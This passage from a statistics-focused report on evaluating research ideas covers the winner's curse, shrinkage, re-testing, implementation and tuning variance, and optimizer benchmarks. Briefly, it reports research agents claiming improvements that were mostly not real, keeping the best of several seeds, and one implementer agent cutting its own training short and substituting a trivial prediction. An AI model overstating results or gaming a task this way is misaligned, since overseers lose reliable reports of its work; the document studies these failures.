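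Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses for the main experiment before running it. They used two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They ran each setting with eight seeds. The overstatement in the table is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

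| Setting | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The overstatement was 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items and 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items gained 12.5 points on their own selection set while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also produced instructions that were actually better on TREC, but it made no detectable difference to their quality on GSM8K.

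Prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions, show the same bias. GEPA picks the candidate with the best score on a validation set that it uses throughout its search. Hu and Tang started it from an instruction that was already good and gave it 16 validation items. Its validation scores rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When GEPA started from a simple instruction, it collected 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256 items on the same budget. The real gains were about the same, so the small set did little harm to the search, even though it made the reported progress far too high.

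### Why stricter acceptance did not help

One apparent remedy for a loop that accepts lucky changes is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three rules besides accepting any positive gain. The first was a significance test at the 5% level. The second, a "Bayes gate", estimated each candidate's true gain using the typical effects seen in earlier pilot runs, and accepted the candidate only if the estimate was positive. The third, select-then-confirm, picked the winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

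Stricter rules helped for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the simple rule's average decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes gate did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. This benefit disappeared over whole runs with a reused selection set. With 16 items, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below the simple rule on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was significant. The significance test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below the simple rule on the two TREC settings, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to pass it. On the larger model, it accepted one change in eight runs.

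Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same items has the side effect of making the simple rule stricter. Once an instruction has won partly by luck, challengers have to beat its inflated score on those same items. They call this lock-in. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first generation overstated their gain by 9.1 points, almost exactly what the model predicts for fresh items. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won a selection, overstated their gain by 5.2 points, while the model for fresh items predicts 9.7. When Hu and Tang drew new items every generation in one small experiment, the loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller real gain (14.4 points, compared with 21.3).

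These results come from rewriting short instructions, where trying another candidate takes very few resources. In research on training methods, a false win can redirect weeks of experiments, so a rule that rarely accepts a candidate might do better there than it did in these loops.

### Agents that build on false wins

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined logs of existing agent runs on several open-ended tasks to see how often agents doing research pursue a lucky result. Two of the tasks were the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster than the standing record, and Chip-Bench, where they optimize hardware designs. Both tasks log the actual result of each experiment, so Shi and colleagues could compare it with the agent's conclusion.

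On the speedrun, only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements had really beaten the run's best result so far. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, because rerunning one configuration changed the loss by more than most changes to the configuration did. The agents' conclusions were still somewhat informative, since only 1% of the experiments they called failures were real improvements. On Chip-Bench, their conclusions were almost uninformative, since 29% of the claimed improvements were real, compared with 31% of the experiments where the agent drew no conclusion. Some of the claims counted as wrong may be less wrong than they look, because an agent can call a result an improvement when it beats only the original baseline.

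The agents then built further experiments on their conclusions, so a lucky result could also waste the work that followed it. On the speedrun, later experiments modified or extended 91% of the claimed improvements. Of these 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real.

In a third task, where agents fine-tune a small language model to score well on a benchmark, Shi and colleagues found agents selecting for luck directly by running the same recipe with several seeds and keeping the best score. Because the recipe doesn't change, $s=0$ and the best run's entire lead over the average run is noise. With 16 seeds and a seed standard deviation of 1 point, the best score overstates the recipe's expected score by 1.77 points on average.

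### What selection does to a proposer and a judge

If the training algorithm uses every result, as GRPO does, lucky and unlucky errors largely cancel over many samples. If it trains the proposer only on the ideas with the best results, or builds new ideas from them as an evolutionary search does, the selected results contain more good luck than bad. The proposer then gets credit for an advantage over other ideas that is partly due to luck.

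Selection also favours ideas with erratic results. In a batch of 20 ideas that are all worth nothing, ten might leave training stable, with a noise standard deviation of 1 point, and ten might make it unstable, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One of the unstable ideas would then get the best measured result about 96% of the time. A proposer trained on such winners would learn to suggest changes that make training unstable.

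A reward that never goes below zero has a similar effect without any explicit selection, since it counts good luck and ignores bad luck. The system for discovering linear attention architectures rewards each candidate this way, for improving on the best model known so far. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $e$, an idea that exactly equals that model earns an average reward of

$$E[\max(0,m)] = \frac{e}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,e.$$

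With $e=1$, a worthless idea earns 0.40 points on average, more than an idea that reliably adds 0.3. The best model so far is also a past winner, so its recorded score probably includes some luck that new ideas also have to beat.

The problem affects a judge's training data because researchers choose which results to publish. The idea from the previous section has a true gain of half a point and a seed standard deviation of 1. If laboratories test it with one run per arm and publish only gains that pass a 5% significance test, a gain must exceed 2.77 points to be published. About one attempt in 20 would pass, and the published gains would average 3.4 points, nearly seven times the true gain. A judge trained on these papers would learn that such ideas add over three points.

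Inflated results can mislead even a judge that only ranks ideas, because some results are inflated more than others. The inflation grows with the noise of the benchmark and with the number of attempts behind the reported score. Researchers get many chances at a lucky result when an idea is easy to vary, and a judge can recognise such ideas from their descriptions. Leaderboards, from which Mule and colleagues took their pairs, may have this problem too, since teams have an incentive to submit the best of their attempts.

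### Shrinkage

The formula for the true lead can also be used to correct the measured gains. This correction, called shrinkage, multiplies each gain's distance from the average by $R$, so the 2.50-point lead in the first example becomes 1.25. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind, in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior assumption about how much the true values vary.

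Shrinkage changes ideas' estimated gains, but it can change their order only when some results are noisier than others. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 1. One idea's result is 1.5 points above average with noise of 0.5, and another's is 2.5 points above average with noise of 2. Their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so their leads shrink to 1.2 and 0.5, and the first idea ranks higher. To calculate this, a researcher needs repeated runs to estimate each idea's noise separately.

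Shrinkage is only as good as the assumed spread of true gains. Hu and Tang's Bayes gate did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run, and finished 5.7 points below the simple rule. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to make the method less fragile by letting the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments. They report less bias than existing methods in simulations and in tests on real data at Meta, even when the model's assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many similar experiments can estimate the spread of true effects fairly well, but a laboratory with a few dozen results on a new problem has much less data to estimate it from.

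### Re-running the winner and auditing it on fresh items

The other remedy is to measure the winner again. If the re-run uses a new seed and new questions, its noise is independent of the noise that helped the idea win, so the new result is right on average. In the example with 16 ideas, it would show a lead of about 1.25 points. Averaging it with the original 2.50 gives 1.88, which is still too high, so a researcher should either report the new result alone or shrink the average. With two runs, reliability rises to 2/3, and multiplying 1.88 by 2/3 gives 1.25 again.

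Re-running several leading ideas and reporting the best new score brings back a weaker form of the winner's curse, because it again selects from noisy results. The later section on costs covers how to divide compute between re-tests and new ideas.

Hu and Tang tested these corrections on the final gains of 151 loops with 16 selection items. In an audit, they scored only the starting and current instructions on items the loop had never used.

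| Estimate of the total gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage from the loop's own data | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias without extra evaluation, but within individual settings its bias still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points under the simple rule. Hu and Tang trace this to error that builds up on a reused selection set. This error shifts all candidates' measured gains together, so comparing candidates can't reveal it. An audit with 64 items used a tenth of the search's resources and did considerably better. Its typical error of 5.7 points was still about as large as the average real gain of 6.2,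 and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred fresh items. Items stop being fresh once someone uses their scores to decide what to keep.

Testing the winner on fresh items is not enough when it is a trained network, because a network that is better due to a lucky seed will also do better on new questions. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to use that network, but it is not evidence that the idea is good. To test the idea, a researcher has to train the network again with new seeds.

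### Sample splitting and its limits

Without fresh test items, a researcher can split the existing ones, choose the winner on one half and measure it on the other. The measurement is then right on average, but the choice is worse. In the example with 16 ideas and $s=e=1$, halving the number of test items doubles the noise variance (if all the noise comes from the items), and the winner's true lead falls by almost a fifth, from 1.25 to 1.02 points. The measurement is also noisier because it uses only half of the items.

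Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce the noise by splitting the test items many times. After the search ends, their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a new pool of test items. In each split, it uses one part of the pool to weight the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the other part to measure their weighted average score. The final estimate is the mean over all splits. SIREN computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items, which takes much less compute than repeating the search.

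The guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, so the interval does not account for luck in the search that produced the shortlist. The guarantee also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, and picking the top candidate violates this condition unless that candidate is clearly ahead. In the main experiments the weights are proportional to $\exp(\text{score})$, with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 10 percentage points higher than another therefore gets only about 11% more weight. The estimate stays close to the shortlist's average, so someone who plans to use the top candidate learns rather little about it from the estimate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the performance they estimate may not match that of the candidate the search returned.

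Splitting fails altogether if the evaluation has a systematic error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decisions where predictive models both choose an action and estimate how well it works, without anyone trying it. In their simplest example, the outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment and then drops sharply to zero near the maximum. A straight line fits most of this curve closely. If the drop begins at 90% of the maximum, the line is highest at the full treatment, where it predicts 95% of the best possible outcome but the true outcome is zero. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't help, because it has the same error.

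Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above the level of random placement. The usual method, model-based evaluation, still showed gains of around 60%. They found that 53 of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions relied on this type of evaluation.

The same could happen to a laboratory that saves compute by letting a judge score a proposer's ideas. It could train one judge to reward the proposer and a second, on separate experiments, to check the result. If both judges overrate the same kind of idea, the proposer will learn to propose that kind, and the second judge will confirm the apparent gain. Running the chosen ideas avoids this problem because it replaces the prediction with a measured outcome.

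Measured outcomes also have systematic errors, however, and picking the best result favors ideas whose systematic errors raise their scores. Suppose that among 16 ideas the true gains, the systematic errors (from small scale, code and settings) and the random errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner's measured lead is then $1.77 \times \sqrt{3} = 3.06$ points, and each of the three contributes 1.02 points. A re-run with new seeds and new questions removes the random part and shows a lead of 2.04 points, but only half of that is real. The other half reappears in every repetition until someone changes the code, the settings or the scale.

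## Separating the idea from its implementation and tuning

Re-running an idea with new seeds and new test questions does not remove the error from the code, $d_{\text{impl}}$, or the error from the settings, $d_{\text{tune}}$. To find these errors, someone has to rewrite the code and tune it again. Until then, an idea's reward can be too high because its programmer was skilled or too low because the learning rate was bad.

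### Four levels of variation

Suppose several implementers write code for the same idea, tune their versions, and train each tuned version with several seeds. The measured gain of idea $i$ in implementation $j$, tuning search $k$ and seed $l$ is

$$m_{ijkl} = \mu + a_i + p_{ij} + t_{ijk} + u_{ijkl}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all ideas, $a_i$ is the idea's own deviation from it, and $p$, $t$ and $u$ are the further deviations due to the program, the tuning and the seed. The model is nested, because each seed effect belongs to one tuned program and each program to one idea. If the deviations are independent, with variances $s^2$, $\sigma_p^2$, $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$, then the average over $J$ implementations, $K$ tuning searches per implementation and $L$ seeds per search has the error variance

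$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{JK} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{JKL}.$$

Extra seeds reduce only the last term. The table shows an invented case with $s = \sigma_p = 1$ point and $\sigma_t = \sigma_u = 0.5$, where each implementer tunes once.

| Design | Final runs per idea | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 implementation, 1 seed | 1 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 implementation, 8 seeds | 8 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
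| 2 implementations, 4 seeds each | 8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 8 implementations, 1 seed each | 8 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

A researcher who checked reliability here by rerunning the experiments with only the seeds changed would overestimate it. The two sets of results would correlate at 0.90 because they share the same programs and settings, but the reliability of a single run is 0.40.

If different people implement each idea, a programmer's skill can be mistaken for the quality of the idea. A crossed design avoids this by having the same implementers work on every idea, with equal tuning budgets and equal numbers of seeds. Suppose implementer A gets gains of 5 and 4 points from two ideas, and B gets 3 and 2. The difference in skill is 2 points, and the first idea is better by 1. If B had coded only the first idea and A only the second, the first would have gained 3 points and the second 4, which is the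 wrong order. If B instead got 1 and 2 in the crossed design, the ideas would rank differently depending on who coded them. Statisticians call this an interaction, and distinguishing it from seed variance requires repeated runs of each combination of idea and implementer.

Even in a crossed design, errors that all the implementers share end up in $a_i$.

### How much the implementer matters

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude-3.5-Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose topics, received a random idea from them without knowing its origin, and spent an average of 103 hours turning it into code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, also unaware of the ideas' origins, wrote 181 reviews. The outcome is therefore a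 score from 1 to 10, not a measured gain, but reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on all four measures. They also finished lower on all four, but that difference is not significant when each idea counts as one observation.

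Random assignment keeps differences in implementers' skill from systematically benefiting either group. Reviewers also rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. Implementers could change experimental details but not the method, and made about three changes per idea, such as using a different dataset or a smaller sample. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which probably lowered those ideas' scores, but the conclusions hold without these projects. Implementers spent more time on human ideas, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for AI ideas.

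Each idea had a single implementer, so the study cannot separate $a_i$ from $p_{ij}$. This hardly affects a comparison between two groups of about 20 ideas, but it would matter a lot for a judge trained on the 43 scores, since a low score could come from a bad idea or from an implementer who struggled with it.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) includes a small crossed experiment in which two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, proposed changes to existing solutions on three machine learning tasks, and each model implemented both its own ideas and the other's. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations scored within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, where the standard deviation is measured across different ideas on the same task. The two scores were identical for 25 ideas.

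The instructions help explain this agreement. In the study's main dataset, the prompt required one self-contained change, specific enough for another engineer to implement from the description alone, and the implementer was told to add nothing else. One of the resulting ideas replaces a regularisation setting of 0.3 with 0.03 in a named line of code, which leaves nothing to interpret. The programs are also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, so there are few places for a mistake. The disagreements came from ideas that left a choice open, such as which additional data to use, and from failed implementations. In one kind of failure, the implementer set its own time limit, stopped training early and used a trivial prediction instead.

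The two implementations agreed on 58 of 66 ideas, but $\sigma_p^2$ may not be negligible. If, hypothetically, the other eight pairs each differed by 2 standard deviations, implementation would account for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes. Many changes in the main dataset also had almost no effect on the score, and two correct implementations of such a change will agree. Some of the disagreement may be training noise, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once per implementer.

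Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately left more choices open in *The Implementation Lottery*. They wrote "mechanism cards" that fix what a change must do, such as filter out uninformative features, but not how, and had a language model write many programs for each card. The largest batch had 18 small classification tasks with four cards each. Two coding setups each wrote 12 fresh programs per card, and each program ran with three seeds. Among programs that a model judged faithful to the card, the standard deviation between implementations was about 1 accuracy point. Seeds mattered much less, since 69% to 83% of complete programs, depending on the batch and setup, had the same accuracy with all three. The differences between programs also carried over to other data, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 in the two setups, so they were not just luck with the test items.

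The score of the best program a system finds can overstate the value of the idea behind it. When Ning and colleagues chose the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its best program, that program beat the baseline by 0.48 points in one setup and 0.80 in the other. Fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. The kept program is still useful to whoever runs it, but most of its gain came from that particular implementation rather than the idea. A few tasks produced most of the gap between kept and fresh programs, however, and on the median task the gap was about 0.03 points. Averaging five programs also did not detectably improve the choice of idea over using one, which suggests that implementation noise, though real, rarely changed which idea won on these tasks.

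Ning and colleagues also calculated how to divide a budget between programs and seeds. If a new program costs $c_M$ and a run costs $c_R$, the best number of seeds per program is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma_{\text{program}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_R}}.$$

On their tasks, writing and checking a program took about three times as long as running it, and running each program with only one seed was still best. Where a run takes hours on many GPUs, writing the code takes little by comparison, so the case for a new program with every run is stronger. The exception is an idea that needs a new tuning search for each program, because the search then becomes part of $c_M$.

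### When the code fails

A program that crashes has no measured gain, so the designer of a reward has to assign one. Si and colleagues used zero, which penalizes complex ideas because the implementer has more chances to fail on them.

With that study's reward of $1/\text{loss}$, a simple idea that only matches the baseline but runs 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.276. A complex idea that runs 60% of the time would need a loss of 2.17 to match that, far below the study's best of 3.141. On the mathematics task, a change of implementer halved the completion rate of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas. To make up for that, an idea at the baseline's accuracy of 48% would have had to reach 96%.

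A proposer can respond to this penalty by avoiding hard ideas. Si and colleagues found that ideas with the longest reasoning ran less often than those with the shortest, and that the reasoning became shorter during training. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, though they did not measure complexity directly.

Any other value for a failure is also a convention, and conclusions can depend on it. Ning and colleagues counted a failed program as a 10% loss of accuracy relative to the baseline. In one of their setups, choosing ideas by the result of a single program did 0.065 points better than choosing by the average of five when a failure counted as no loss, and 0.065 points worse when it counted as a 20% loss. Some failures weren't caused by the code. On one task 55 runs timed out, and 29 of them were no longer counted as failures after a separate check of the load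 on the machines.

Leaving failed implementations out of the reward removes the penalty for them, but it also removes the proposer's incentive to write ideas that can be implemented. Sending a failed idea to a second implementer seems better, because if the second one succeeds, the idea probably didn't cause the first failure.

### Sixteen tuning trials against one

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and both methods' scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point across plausible settings. A researcher tries 16 settings for the new method, reports the best score, and runs the baseline once. On average, the new method then appears 1.77 points better, the same overstatement as for the best of 16 seeds. It scores higher than the baseline 94% of the time, because the single baseline run has only a 1 in 17 chance of being the best of 17 equivalent runs.

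This resembles the winner's curse, but re-running the winner will not reveal the problem. If 80% of the variance comes from the settings and 20% from the seeds, new seeds lower the apparent gain from 1.77 to 1.42 points, and further re-runs lower it no more. The remaining gain is real, but it comes from better settings and isn't evidence for the method. The expected difference falls to zero only if the baseline also gets 16 trials. With four trials, it would still be 0.74 points.

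In Si and colleagues' search on the mathematics task, Claude-4.5-Sonnet simplified the training objective, tuned the settings precisely and reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline supplied with the task. These two scores are not enough to tell how much the same tuning would have improved the baseline.

In 2019 Dodge and colleagues proposed, in *Show Your Work*, that researchers report a method's score as a function of its tuning budget. Someone who has tried $N$ random settings, with scores $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$, can estimate the expected best score from a budget of $n$ trials as

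$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the $N$. The calculation requires only a record of the trials that researchers usually discard, and no extra training.

The curves of two methods can cross, so which method is better can depend on the number of trials. Suppose method A averages 70 points over its settings with a standard deviation of 1, and method B averages 69 with a standard deviation of 2. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is higher for A after one trial (70 to 69), nearly level after four (71.0 to 71.1), and higher for B after 16 (72.5 to 71.8). If an outcome is recorded without its number of trials, a judge trained on it could learn to favor either method.

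Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is not perfectly fair. The trials cover the possible combinations more thinly for a method with six settings than for one with two. An old baseline also benefits from years of other people's tuning.

### Optimizers after careful tuning

Optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights, show how large these effects are in practice. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer, have often claimed to train language models up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW baseline was badly tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, they took a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model and made training up to twice as fast by adjusting only AdamW's learning rate. A new optimizer could therefore have appeared twice as fast as the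 untuned recipe without being any better than AdamW.

They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in three phases:

- For models of 130 to 520 million parameters, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this in six combinations of model size and amount of data.
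- In six further combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.
- For models of 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to the first twelve combinations. A full search for AdamW at this size improved on the formula's loss by no more than 0.003.

The speedup is the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the new optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used. No alternative exceeded 1.4×. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, multiply gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each parameter separately. Their speedup was about 1.3× for the smaller models and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that larger size, Muon's lower loss no longer gave better benchmark scores (an average of 67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW). The original Soap paper tuned its baseline separately and claimed a 1.4× speedup,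 among the closest claims to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured.

Comparing optimizers at the same settings can be unfair because their best settings differ. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, a weaker optimizer. Code can also change which settings are best. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under 500 million parameters.

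The decline with model size may be partly a tuning effect. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used explicit scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay of larger models. With those settings, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of around 1.4× over well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen, Hall and colleagues had checked their formula against a full search only for AdamW, so their Muon runs may have had slightly worse settings, in which case the 1.1× figure understates Muon's speedup.

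Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published a second benchmark in the same month, September 2025. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer at one training length per model size and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. Mars and AdEMAMix, an AdamW variant with a longer memory of past gradients, performed best on their largest standard models (720 million parameters), whereas Wen, Hall and colleagues had found Muon clearly ahead of Mars.

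Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text processed per update. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which should favour Mars because it averages out noise in the gradients. But in their experiments Mars did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones, so this explanation does not fit well. Learning rates are a more plausible cause for the larger models. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, while the best values in Wen, Hall and colleagues' study were 0.004 to 0.008.

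The same optimizer name can refer to different algorithms. In Semenov and colleagues' small-batch tests, the basic version of Muon did worse than AdamW, while a version that applies weight decay to all parameters was the best optimizer tested in the shortest runs. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of the field, Ranganath (2026) concludes that differences in tuning, scale and systems make it hard to tell whether a reported gain comes from a better optimizer. Both benchmarks used far more compute on each idea than an automated reward could, yet a judge would get opposite labels for Muon against Mars depending on which benchmark it learned from.

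### Ease of use as part of an idea's worth

An idea that works at the first attempt is more useful than one that needs an expert programmer and a hundred tuning runs, so the reward could include the effects of implementation and tuning. Ning and colleagues include them by defining an idea's quality as its expected score over the programs that a given implementer would write and over the training seeds, with failures included. This is the right quantity for a laboratory whose own agent will implement the idea repeatedly.

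A reward that counts failed implementations against an idea is the wrong one when someone will implement the idea once and then use it in a large training run. A week of debugging costs little compared with such a run, so the reward should reflect how well the idea works in good code. Laboratories also replace their coding models every few months, and a judge trained on last year's failures would keep giving low scores to ideas that the current model can implement easily.

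The argument is stronger for tuning, because tuning has to be repeated at the target scale, and nobody can afford 16 trials of a frontier training run. In the example with crossing curves, method B wins on small models when both methods are tuned heavily, but method A is the better choice at frontier scale unless a rule can transfer B's best settings from small runs. The experiments behind the reward should therefore give the method and the baseline the same tuning budget, matched to what the eventual user can afford.

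A single number cannot serve all these users. If a laboratory records for each idea whether the code ran, how much the idea improved results when it did, who implemented it, and how many settings they tried, it can recompute the reward for a different implementer or budget without rerunning the experiments.

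## How well cheap evaluations rank candidates

Good code and fair tuning do not reduce $d_{\text{scale}}$, the error from testing an idea at a smaller scale than the one it is intended for. Laboratories accept this error because they cannot test every idea at the target scale. If the error were the same for every idea, like the error from a shared baseline, it would not change their ranking.

An experimenter can make a run cheaper in five main ways:

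- stop the training early, or use a shorter training schedule;
- train on less data;
- train a smaller model;
- train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, and score each candidate with the weights it inherits (weight sharing);
- skip the training and calculate a score from the untrained network (a zero-cost proxy).

The closer a scaled-down run is to the full experiment, the higher its fidelity. When several shortcuts are combined, their savings multiply. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes a hundredth of the compute.

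### Rank correlation, decision accuracy and regret

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the candidates' ranks in the cheap runs and their ranks at the target scale. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, decision accuracy, the share in the same order, is therefore $(1+\tau)/2$. A $\tau$ of 0.8 then means the cheap runs order 90% of pairs correctly.

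These measures give every pair the same weight, while a researcher cares mostly about the best candidates. Regret is the loss from choosing by the proxy. If $y_i$ is the performance of candidate $i$ at the target scale, and a researcher fully trains the $k$ candidates with the best cheap scores and keeps the best of them, then

$$\text{regret}_k = \max_i y_i - \max_{i\,\in\,\text{proxy's top }k} y_i.$$

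A proxy can have an excellent rank correlation and still be bad at picking the best candidate. Suppose that proxy runs order the worst 90 of 100 candidates perfectly and place the ten best above them, but in reverse. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 99.1%, and Spearman's correlation is 0.998. But the top-ranked candidate is actually the tenth best. Fully training only that candidate would lose the whole gap between first and tenth, which fully training the top ten would avoid.

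Even ordinary errors make low-compute evaluations less reliable for ranking the best candidates than for ranking all of them. If low-compute and full-scale scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.90, their correlation among the best tenth of candidates is 0.65, because those candidates' scores are closer together while the errors are as large as before. For this reason, *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022), a comparison of zero-cost proxies, also reports the share of the true top $K$ that appears in the proxy's top $K$.

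### Successive halving and Hyperband

A researcher with a fixed compute budget can test many candidates briefly or a few for longer. Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one remains. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) showed in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* that this method, originally designed for noisy measurements, also works for training curves that settle towards a final value.

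Its weakness is that the user has to decide how many candidates to start with. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid this decision by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. Each of these runs is a bracket. By default a bracket keeps a third of its candidates at each cut. If the longest run takes 81 units of training, Hyperband produces this schedule:

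| Bracket | 1 unit | 3 units | 9 units | 27 units | 81 units | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 405 |
| B | – | 34 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 363 |
| C | – | – | 15 | 5 | 1 | 351 |
| D | – | – | – | 8 | 2 | 378 |
| E | – | – | – | – | 5 | 405 |

In bracket A, 81 candidates train for one unit each. The best 27 go on to three units, the best nine of those to nine units, and so on. Each of the five rounds takes 81 units if every run starts from scratch, so the bracket takes 405 units. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561. Continuing from saved checkpoints lowers the bracket's total to 297.

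Now suppose that most candidates have a loss of about $3.20 + 0.80/\sqrt{r}$ after $r$ units, but one learns more slowly and ends lower, with a loss of $3.00 + 1.50/\sqrt{r}$.

| Units of training | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical candidate | 4.00 | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| Late bloomer | 4.50 | 3.87 | 3.50 | 3.29 | 3.17 |

The late bloomer takes the lead after about 12 units. Bracket A drops it after one unit, and brackets B and C would also drop it at their first cut. Only D and E train every candidate long enough to find it, and they hold 13 of Hyperband's 143 candidates, so Hyperband would miss this late bloomer ten times out of eleven. Li and colleagues point out that candidates need more training before the first cut if their losses converge slowly or if their final losses are close together, but the experimenter usually doesn't know either in advance.

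### What architecture search found

Researchers first tested these shortcuts systematically in architecture search, the automated choice of a network's structure. They trained every network in some small families and published the results, so anyone could compare a shortcut's ranking of the networks with their actual ranking. NAS-Bench-201, for example, covers 15,625 networks, which differ in the operations on six connections.

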